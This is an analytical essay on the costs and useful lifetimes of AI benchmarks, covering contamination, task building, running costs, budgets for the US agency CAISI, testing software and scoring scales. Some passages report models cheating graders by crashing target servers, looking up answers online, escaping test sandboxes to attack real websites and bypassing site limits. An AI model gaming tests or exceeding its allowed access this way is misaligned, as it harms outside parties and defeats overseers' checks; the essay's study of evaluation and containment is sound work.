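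Tools can also change comparisons between models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI search agents, gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With tools, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%, which cut the gap from about 24 points to 3.

Testers therefore need to record their set-up along with the score. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on the benchmark. Someone who compares a January score with a March score could attribute a gain from the new software to the model.

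### Fresh questions and hidden ones

The usual answer to contamination is to keep writing new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. It draws these facts from sources such as earthquake records and film databases, and leaves out famous events that a model might learn about quickly.

The work is slow. Each question writer first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. A finished question stayed in the test only if three other people each failed to find the answer within 30 minutes. That check alone took at least 500 hours for the 335 questions that remained. Other reviewers confirmed that each answer was correct and unique, and that nobody could have worked it out from older pages.

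Without searching, every model answered fewer than 2% of the new questions. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both tests, so the drop probably isn't because the new questions are harder. The paper argues that models had been guessing BrowseComp answers from general knowledge and using the web to confirm them. If so, a test of search can lose its value without any leak, because models know more.

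However, later models may soon learn the answers to new questions in training, and the owner will then have to pay for another set. Each new set may also be slightly harder or easier than the last, so the owner needs to run some older models on it to keep the scores comparable. New questions also don't stop models from getting better at searching.

Hiding questions is cheaper. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, suggests that benchmark owners share solutions only on request, or make them harder for programs to collect. OpenAI recommends passwords, and marker text that lets developers filter test files out of their training data. The markers work only if every developer filters out the marked files. Blocking websites during the test also helps. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught some models looking up answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts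 many benchmarks, and that their performance fell when it blocked the site.

There is little direct evidence on how much longer hidden tests last, because the study of 60 benchmarks included only four private ones. Secrecy doesn't fix bad scoring. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, includes private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating in Hamin and Edelman's table, at least 4.8% of runs. Models crashed the target server by brute force instead of exploiting the flaw, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

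Secrecy can even make such faults last longer, because fewer outsiders can inspect the tasks. It also doesn't stop a test from saturating as models really improve. Experts privately write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval, a test of office work, but Burnham already considered it close to saturated.

### Tasks that can get harder

Tom Adamczewski designed MirrorCode so that its makers could keep raising the difficulty. The set-up is the same for a command with a few dozen lines of code as for the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. If models master the small programs, Epoch AI can add larger ones without inventing a new kind of test.

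Models had saturated some early tasks in that range before the benchmark came out, though Adamczewski did not say how many. The published version has 25 programs in three sizes. According to The Decoder, every model tested could reliably recreate small ones such as uuid, and none could recreate any of the large ones. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs and uses the other 15.

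Those 15 may not last as long as a top score of 56% suggests. A model must pass every check to get credit for a program, and failed attempts typically pass 90% or more of the checks, so a modest improvement could turn many failures into passes. Adamczewski's best guess was that early-2026 models could already recreate programs of up to about 100,000 lines with a larger computing budget.

Larger programs also take longer to test. One run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, though the leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven. With large enough programs, testing would take up much of the time before the next model is released.

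Program size is also only one kind of difficulty. In MirrorCode, a model always knows exactly what the finished program should do and can check its progress, and Adamczewski thinks this is why models can keep working for so long. A bigger program doesn't test whether a model can handle a vague request from a customer, so an agency that wants to measure this will need another test.

### Problems that nobody has solved

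Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is appealing because its problems are unsolved, so a model can't look up or remember the answers. Each mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program that checks solutions to it. Many people can do this at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem, and good ideas are scarce. Burnham hasn't been impressed by the problems AI systems suggest.

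Each problem is good for only one round of testing, because once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training or find it online, and their success means less. Within a round, a tester can compare several models fairly by giving them the same problems on the same day, before any solution is public. Suppose three models attempt ten new problems in June and solve four, two and none. The comparison is fair, but rough because there are so few problems. In December, the tester needs ten new problems and should run the best June model on them too. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier problems.

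The difficulty of an unsolved problem is also hard to judge in advance. If every model fails all ten problems, the tester has paid ten mathematicians and still can't rank the models. But a correct solution has value beyond the test, because some mathematician wanted the answer.

### What money can slow

Of the reasons tests lose value, faulty tasks are the easiest to fix with money. OpenAI's second audit started with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. AI agents that audited the same 286 tasks found 200 broken, while the engineers found 249, so some of this work is getting cheaper. Careful design can also prevent faults. Epoch AI scores MirrorCode in a separate environment that the model can't reach, and none of the agents it told to cheat succeeded.

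A repair may extend a test's useful life by less than its owner hopes, though. The 82 or so faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had left the best model only about three points of room. Suppose OpenAI had repaired all 82, and the best model, having passed none of them before, now passed half. Its score would have jumped to 89%, leaving 11 points of room instead of three. At one point a month, the recent pace on that benchmark, the repair would have added about eight months. At seven points a month, the pace on SWE-Bench Pro, it would have added little more than one month. If the model had passed all 82, its score would have been 97%, and the repair would have shown that the test was already finished.

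Money can also reduce contamination, but the funder has to keep spending it, because new questions get old and someone has to read the transcripts every time a model takes the test. Correcting results that are too low also takes continued spending, because each improvement in tools is a reason to test important models again. A funder has less control over whether models are trained for a test's format, since developers choose what to train on, but it can pay for several different tests of the same skill and keep some of them obscure. Preventing models from recognizing tests may well become more expensive as they get better at noticing artificial details.

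Real gains in AI ability make a test's results obsolete even when every task is sound and secret. Once models can do the tasks, no repair will make them hard again. The owner can use harder tasks and keep the benchmark's name and software, but this amounts to a new test. How soon the owner needs another depends on how fast AI improves.

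## What it costs to build, run and renew tests

A public body that wants working tests year after year has to pay to build the first tests, run each new model through them, replace them when they expire, and employ people throughout. The running cost depends on how many models come out and what their makers charge. The renewal cost depends on how long the tests last, so a budget holder who misjudges a test's useful life is most likely to be surprised by this cost.

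### Building

The full set of GPQA science questions cost about $100,000. The Diamond version keeps 198 of them, so the total comes to about $500 per Diamond question.

Long agent tasks cost far more, because someone has to find out how long they take a person. If METR wanted two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of specialists' time. That could easily cost over $1 million, or a little more than $300 an hour, not including task design. Failed attempts add to the cost, because only successful ones count as baselines. These costs help explain why METR relied on estimates of human completion time for most of its longest tasks.

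This cost also grows as AI improves. If tasks have to get longer as fast as models' time horizons do, and horizons double every 196 days, baselines for the same number of tasks will cost about 3.6 times as much a year later.

The prices that companies charge AI developers for tasks are another guide to costs. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or buy such tasks. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task, and one said that $20,000 was possible but rare. A copy of an ordinary website for an agent to work in costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program, costs about $300,000. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add $1,000 to the price of each.

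Developers buy most of these tasks to train models. If a seller also offers a public buyer's test tasks to a developer, the developer may train its next model on them. Two founders of task-building companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. At $2,000 each, a thousand tasks cost $2 million. Exclusive rights would raise that to between $8 million and $10 million, if the $2,000 price is for tasks that several customers share.

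More money doesn't automatically buy good tasks faster. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

Language models can now do much of the work of building a test. For *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, a model built each task in one to two hours for $35 to $40, and people then reviewed it. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, cost $1,611 in model fees, but that covers only the 144 cases kept out of 720 produced. If the discarded cases cost as much each, the total was about $8,000. For *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reason about what others know, generating one task cost $0.74, but getting one that passed every check took about 13 attempts and cost $9.70. The figures for *DRBench Pro* and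 *EnactToM* leave out the pay of the people who designed the process.

Tasks that are cheap to build may also stop being useful sooner. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 31 computer tasks to an initial 46 built by hand, and 30 of the new ones came from a largely automatic process. The process takes a working scientific or engineering program and records what it does in nine situations. The agent sees six of the results and has to write a program that also gives the right results in the other three. When the benchmark came out in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had already solved 24 of these 30 tasks, but only 13 of the other 47.

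This doesn't prove that building tasks automatically makes them easy. Agents can check their work against the six examples, and that may lower the difficulty more than the building method does. But someone who paid for those 30 tasks to track the best models has only six left that GPT-6 Astra can't do.

### Running

The cost of running a test is roughly the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the price of an attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine agent benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per attempt.

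The price of an attempt varies widely. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two percentage points apart. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else together. Paying for more reasoning doesn't reliably raise scores, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to pay to try several set-ups.

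Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination once, but an agent that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next. In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) cite a customer-service test on which the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on eight runs out of eight. They calculate that repeating everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. An agency deciding whether to trust an agent with people's benefit claims would probably need that many repeats, though one that only wants an average score could use fewer.

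Some tests are expensive to run even on a single model. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one full run costs about $9,500. The agent's work accounts for about $8,000 of that, at $400 a paper. A second model then grades the work for about $66 a paper, as *PaperBench* (2025) reports, and the rest is mostly rented hardware. A version that grades only the code costs about $4,200 in total, but a buyer can't use it to find out whether the code produces the paper's results.

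Newer models can cost much more to test. Li and colleagues estimate that one pass through their 77 tasks costs $285 for Hunyuan hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. Testing all 15 models in the study once cost about $56,000, more than half of which went to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI points out that the price of any fixed level of capability falls fast. However, a government tracking the frontier has to pay for the newest models.

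Most of the money went on tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed. It used an average of $664 on each of these, because it kept working until the three-hour limit, compared with $101 on each task it solved. If it could solve all 77 tasks for $101 each, a full pass would cost about $7,800 instead of $30,581. So a hard test is expensive to run while it is still informative, and gets cheaper as models saturate it.

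Stopping attempts early saves a lot of money, but it can change the results. In Li and colleagues' trial, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solutions. They ignored discounts for repeated text, so the first hour's true share of spending is probably higher. A one-hour limit would hardly have affected GPT-6 Astra, which found nearly all its solutions in that time, but it would have moved hy4 from fourth place to ninth, because hy4 takes longer over each step.

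Staff time adds to the cost of running tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover the organisation's other costs. At that rate, a week of one employee's time costs about $7,000. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, before they wrote shared software that cut the time to hours. For ScienceAgentBench, where the average run cost $13 in model fees, a week of set-up costs about as much as 500 runs.

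The shared software needs upkeep as well. Several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface. Kapoor and colleagues also had to throw out one set of results they had already paid for, because a scaffold contained examples from the test.

### Getting the same answer from fewer tasks

Running only part of a test saves money, and it works well for question sets. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a Stanford benchmark with about 65,000 questions that could cost more than $10,000 to run on one model. They ranked models using smaller and smaller samples of questions and found that they could often cut the work by a factor of 100, and sometimes 200, with little change in the ranking.

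The reason is that most of the questions repeat information the tester already has. Suppose two models would score 60% and 70% on all 65,000 questions. On a random 650, each score would typically be off by about two points, so the better model would almost always come out ahead. If the true scores were 69% and 70%, the tester would need all 65,000 questions to be equally sure.

Perlitz and colleagues used this to design a cheaper procedure. Every model starts with a small sample of questions. Only models that might rank near the top go on to larger samples, and those that might be the best get the full set. The 200-fold saving comes from dropping weak models early, so an agency that tests only frontier models would save much less. The questions also have to come from every subject, because the ranking became unreliable when Perlitz and colleagues varied which whole datasets they included.

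Agent tests have far fewer tasks to spare. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight, with between 45 and 307 tasks each, so a hundredfold cut would leave three at most. The tasks in a test also resemble each other less than exam questions do, and an agent's success on one does little to predict its success on another. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a small set of tasks that ranks agents correctly with one scaffold may rank them wrongly with another.

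Ndzomga's solution is to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about which agent is better is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of them pass, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero when all pass or all fail. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. The shortened tests ranked agents in almost the same order as the full ones. On the benchmarks with cost data, the rule saved about $447 per agent, out of roughly $800.

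The short test has drawbacks for government testing. It gives a ranking but a poor estimate of the full score. Five to ten agents have to take the whole test first so that the tester knows which tasks to keep, and the tester has to run everything again after a big jump in ability. The rule also removes the tasks that every agent fails, which are the ones an agency needs to rule out a danger.

Some tests can hardly be shortened. The Well measures how good a model design is at predicting physical systems such as exploding stars. To test one new design, the tester has to train it 80 times, for 12 hours each time, at a total cost of about $2,400. Ghosh and colleagues know of no general way to shorten such tests, because the trained model is the thing being tested.

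### From a price to a yearly cost

Dividing a test's price by its useful life gives only a rough yearly cost. The equivalent annual cost also includes interest, because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere.

Suppose a suite of tests costs C and lasts L years, and the interest rate is r. If the owner replaces it every L years forever, the whole series of purchases costs C / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) in today's money. A payment of A every year forever is worth A/r today. Setting these equal gives the yearly payment that would cover all the purchases:

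equivalent annual cost = C·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

At 3% interest, a $10 million suite costs about $2.2 million a year if it lasts five years, $6.9 million if it lasts 18 months and $20.4 million if it lasts six months. At 7% the figures are $2.4 million, $7.3 million and $21.0 million. For short-lived tests, the lifetime L affects the annual cost much more than the interest rate does, so finance ministries would do better to debate L than the rate.

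Under the formula, GPQA's annual cost depends on its useful life, which is disputed. It cost about $52,000 a year if it was useful for two years, as Greg Burnham believes, or $103,000 if it was useful for only one.

It also shows that a cheap, short-lived test can be the better buy. A $40 task that lasts three months costs about $163 a year, while a $2,000 task that lasts two years costs about $1,045. An agency that can get its answer from the cheap task should buy a new one every three months. The expensive task is worth buying only if the cheap one is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

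Time spent building a test suite shortens its useful life, because models keep improving during that time. Suppose designers choose tasks that they expect to stay informative for 18 months from that day, and building takes six months. The suite is then useful for only a year, and its cost rises from $6.9 million a year to $10.3 million. If the tasks stay informative for five years, the same delay raises the cost only from $2.2 million a year to $2.4 million. If they stay informative for six months, the suite is out of date on the day it is finished. Even if building took only three months, keeping such a suite going would cost about $41 million a year.

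### A programme with 40 staff

A hypothetical agency might buy $10 million of test suites from outside experts and spend $4 million a year running them. It might also employ 40 people at $350,000 each, or $14 million a year, to choose the tests, run them and explain the results. Those staff would cost nearly as much as CAISI's entire current budget of about $15 million. The $4 million would pay for about 12 rounds of testing the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with eight repeats, or for running GPT-6 Astra through Li and colleagues' 77 tasks 130 times.

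| Useful life of the suites after release | Renewal | Running | Staff | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.2 million | $4 million | $14 million | $20.2 million |
| 18 months | $6.9 million | $4 million | $14 million | $24.9 million |
| 6 months | $20.4 million | $4 million | $14 million | $38.4 million |

When the suites last five years, staff account for more than two-thirds of the total cost and renewal is the smallest item. Renewal costs more than running the tests once the suites' useful life falls below about two years and eight months, and more than staff once it falls below just under nine months. The second threshold is the price of the suites divided by the yearly staff bill, which is 10/14 of a year here. With 20 staff instead of 40, renewal would become the largest item at about 18 months.

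Nine months isn't an extreme assumption. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less time than that, though GPQA lasted longer by any estimate. A real agency would own a mixture of short-lived and longer-lived suites, and should do this calculation separately for each.

The table uses an assumed cost of $10 million for each replacement. The actual cost could be higher, because human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer, or lower, because the agency may not have to rebuild everything. Li and colleagues kept all 46 of their original tasks when they extended the benchmark, and spent part of their effort repairing faults in them. But renewal adds some running costs, because some older models have to take the new tests too.

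### IFP's estimate for CAISI

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all of its work under the US government's AI Action Plan. A smaller version that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards would cost $26 million. IFP reached these figures by listing the work, estimating how many people each part needs, and comparing the result with organisations such as UK AISI.

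The $84 million version includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing the findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million covers leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

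IFP assumes that the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". CAISI could therefore hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work, such as running evaluations, once they had built the first tests.

For some of CAISI's work this may be right. One of its jobs is to check Chinese models for propaganda, and a set of politically sensitive questions doesn't become useless because models get more capable (though developers could train models to pass it). The claim is much less plausible for tests of hacking. UK AISI can no longer use its hardest simulated network to show that a frontier model lacks the skill, because two models have already broken into it. IFP itself calls testing for hidden backdoors an open research problem, on which CAISI could usefully employ many more people. Researchers are unlikely to solve such a problem once and then leave the test unchanged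 for years.

If the assumption is wrong, $84 million may still be enough, because it is a yearly budget that pays the test builders whether they are building the first tests or the fifth set. But CAISI would lose the chance to move them to other work. How much that matters depends on how many of them there are, and the $24.6 million also pays for standards, which don't saturate, such as guidance on designing secure data centres.

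We can roughly calculate the point at which the budget would no longer be enough. At $350,000 per person, the $24.6 million budget pays for about 70 people. The calculation also needs three assumptions, which are invented. Suppose that half of these people build tests, that they need two years to build a complete set, and that CAISI releases each test as soon as it is ready. A complete set then takes 35 people two years, or 70 person-years.

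If each test lasts five years, 14 people can keep the set up to date and the other 21 can move to other work, much as IFP expects. If tests last two years, all 35 have to keep building. If they last 18 months, CAISI needs 47 builders and about $4 million more a year. If they last six months, it needs 140 builders, which would add about $37 million to the $84 million. The estimate therefore holds even if tests last much less than five years, but not if they expire as quickly as the shortest-lived tests.

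The risk is greater if Congress treats hiring engineers early as a reason to cut the development budget later. CAISI would then lose the engineers who build its tests at about the time its first tests expired. Similarly, IFP suggests drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, which would suit a test that lasts for years better than one that needs replacing every few months.

Like the agency in the table, CAISI could also pay outsiders to build the replacements. IFP sets contracts and grants at 10% of staff and overhead costs, or about $7 million a year. That would cover renewing a $10 million suite every 18 months, with almost nothing left for other contracts. If the suite lasted six months, it would cover about a third of the renewal cost.

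## Which technical parts outlast the tests

When a test expires, its owner rarely has to replace all of it. The questions may be useless while the software that ran them and the records of old runs are still valuable. The table lists the main parts, roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lived. The lifetimes are judgements, because most of these parts have existed for only a few years.

| Part | What wears it out | Rough lifetime (judgement) |
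|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answer keys | Better models, leaked answers, undiscovered faults | A few months to 3 years |
| Human baselines | Changes to the tasks, and people starting to work with AI | 2 to 5 years |
| Test environments | Changes in outside software, and models that can get out | 1 to 3 years, but containment may fail at the next jump in ability |
| Testing software | Lack of maintenance | 2 to 3 years if one organisation uses it, 5 to 10 if many do |
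| Stored run records | Missing settings and lost files | 10 years or more |
| Scales that link old and new tests | Too few models that took both | 10 years or more, if someone keeps adding tests |
| Statistical methods | Very little | Decades |

Budgeting for the parts separately can change the total a lot. In an invented example, $6 million of a $10 million suite pays for tasks and human baselines that last 18 months, and $4 million pays for environments and software that last five years. At 3% interest, renewal costs about $5.0 million a year, compared with $6.9 million if the agency had to replace everything every 18 months.

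### Tasks and human baselines

Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Individual tasks can last longer, because a test needs easy tasks as well as hard ones. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, although about a third of those needed revision after less than a year. Some had confusing descriptions, and some were easy to pass by cheating.

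A human baseline remains an accurate record of how long people took on a task, provided the task doesn't change. But it is hard to get enough baselines for new tasks. Even as METR added long tasks, the number of long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five.

Baselines also become less relevant as people start using AI at work. If everyone in an office already uses it, the time a person needs without AI is a poor guide to what the next model will add. An agency would then need a second baseline for people working with AI.

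### What a saturated test can still measure

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Owners often retire a benchmark once it is saturated, but in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using CORE-Bench Hard after it had become saturated to see what else they could learn.

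Nadgir and colleagues first found faults that weaker agents hadn't got far enough to run into. Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading a result from an existing file without running the code. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, but the best agent then scored 100% on the resulting 39.

The corrected test could still distinguish agents in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and one version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The scaffold made an even larger difference, with GPT-5.4 scoring 94.9% on one and 51.3% on another.

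Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their stated confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. A buyer therefore couldn't use it to decide which results to check.

These measurements are more useful to someone choosing a product than to a government tracking the most capable models. Some also go out of date quickly. The cost comparison, for example, is accurate only until a company changes its prices or releases another model.

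Nadgir and colleagues then ran a small randomised trial to find out how much an agent helps a person. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did the work on its own after a person started it.

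The five participants also wrote the study, and they knew when they were using AI. The trial had no verified correct answers, so it measured speed but not accuracy. A twofold speed-up is still plausible, but an agency shouldn't assume the same gain for its own staff. The trial used papers chosen separately from the benchmark, so only the type of task and the team's experience with it carried over. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence that the old test itself was still useful.

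### Environments that stop being safe

Test environments can break over time because a software package no longer installs or a website has changed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports environment errors in about 40% of runs on CORE-Bench and on AssistantBench, a test of web research. Engineers can fix most of these faults and keep copies of the software versions that worked.

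Containment is harder to preserve because it depends on the model being tested. A gap in the barrier around a test may be harmless for years if models can't find or exploit it, then become dangerous when a more capable model is tested.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had reached real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, even though the tasks hadn't become too easy.

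Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts before they happen. It also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation by having the model look for weaknesses and then try to escape, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Because each new model needs its own check, part of the cost of containment becomes a running cost.

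These measures didn't settle the matter. About six weeks later, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, a test such as LiveBrowseComp, whose questions depend on recent web pages, can't run as designed, even if its questions are still hard. A tester could save a copy of the relevant pages, but would have to keep updating it and would no longer be testing the model on the live web.

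UK AISI faced the same trade-off before its incident in August. It had deliberately turned on internet access because a human attacker would have it too. Even a sealed environment can reveal more than its owner expects. In April, AISI put an agent in one and found that the agent could work out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

In the $10 million example, suppose that half of the $4 million for environments and software pays for containment, and the agency has to rebuild it every year instead of every five years. Renewal then costs about $6.6 million a year, which cancels most of the saving from parts that last.

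### Inspect and the cost of keeping software alive

In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running AI tests. A tester uses it to set up tasks, connect a model to tools, score the results and save a log of each run. None of this depends on particular questions, so the tester can replace every task and keep the software.

METR built its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023 and used it for two to three years before moving its time-horizon suite to Inspect in January 2026. The expanded task set it introduced at the same time was nearly saturated by February.

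To check the effect of switching software from Vivaria to Inspect, METR ran five models on its old tasks with both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These changes were within METR's margins of error, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria. METR thinks the scaffold it used with Vivaria suited them slightly better. An agency that switched without such a check could mistake the effect of new software for a change in the models.

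By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, according to AISI. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, abandoned its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. AISI has an interest in presenting Inspect well, but METR and Apollo's decisions to give up software they had already paid for are better evidence than the number of contributors.

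The cost of upkeep is easier to see in Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests that grew from about 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 200 a year later. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintained it in 2025, expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November 2025, enough for 1.2 full-time staff. It wanted three, so it raised another $50,000 from donors, bringing the budget to about £90,000. At that rate, upkeep would cost £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 for each of the roughly 90 tests in the collection at the time.

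This money goes on tests that other people have already written. An update to a widely used Hugging Face library stopped some of them from working. Other changes are harder to spot because the test still runs but gives different results. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain that maintainers run each new version on part of the test and investigate if the score differs from the original by more than 5%. They often have to investigate because the original researchers didn't publish all their settings. The maintainers also have to repeat their manual checks whenever someone updates a test.

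Sharing software spreads these costs, but Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a central collection can affect everyone who uses it. Maintainers also have to control who changes the code. Generality Labs, the new maintainer that released *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, accepts changes only from people it has approved in advance.

Inspect is only two and a half years old, so a lifetime of five to ten years is partly a guess. HELM dates from 2022, and four years later *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) still used HELM's software to run benchmarks.

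### Run records

A run record contains what a model did on each task, ideally with every setting the tester used. People can return to it with questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed saved transcripts and found that models had reached the internet during tests as early as April. The Next Web later reported that the company had scanned 481 million transcripts for such cases. Hamin and Edelman also searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating.

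Records also matter because old models become unavailable. When METR changed its suite, it recalculated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Once a company withdraws a model, an agency can't replace results it didn't save.

Records from different testers are hard to combine. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats and designed a common one, Every Eval Ever. Each file records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and how to interpret the score. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Programs convert logs from Inspect, HELM and another common toolkit to this format.

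By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Akhtar and colleagues have used some of the data in their study of saturation.

Many of the records are incomplete, though. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Such details can change scores substantially. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they used different testing software.

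Batzner and colleagues showed the value of fuller records by running three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each answer with the official one. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions. On another, the official answers from one model family were blank and scored zero. Anyone who saw only the total scores could have mistaken these faults for differences in ability.

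An agency should therefore save the individual answers as well as the totals. It can't always publish the answers, because publishing them could contaminate the test and because transcripts of hacking tests may contain working attacks.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Examiners have long had to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI adapted one of their methods, called item response theory, for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

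expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but improving models move through its useful range sooner. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gained an invented 15 points a year, they would cross that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in more than two years on WeirdML.

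In an invented example of the link, model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

Suppose that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and that the old test's difficulty is 130. Model A scored 50% on it, so its capability is also 130. We can rearrange the formula to find model B:

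C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

For a score of 73%, this gives ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1, or about 10, so model B is at 140. Model B scored 27% on the new test, which gives about −10, so that test's difficulty must be about 150. Model C scored 50% on the new test, so it is also at about 150. That puts it 20 points ahead of model A, although the two never took the same test.

The formula predicts that model C would score 88% on the old test. A model at 180 would score 99.3% and one at 190 would score 99.8%, so the old test is nearly useless for comparing those two. But it still determines the positions of models A and B, and without model B nobody could place the new test on the scale. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

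The link is only as reliable as the scores of the models that connect the tests. Suppose model B had seen some of the new test's questions in training and scored 38% instead of 27%. The new test would then seem easier than it is, with a difficulty of about 145, and model C would be rated about five points too low. With many connecting models, one such error would matter less.

Anthropic has this problem with its own version of Epoch AI's index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with the public index. An agency with secret tests would have the same problem unless it also ran enough models on public tests.

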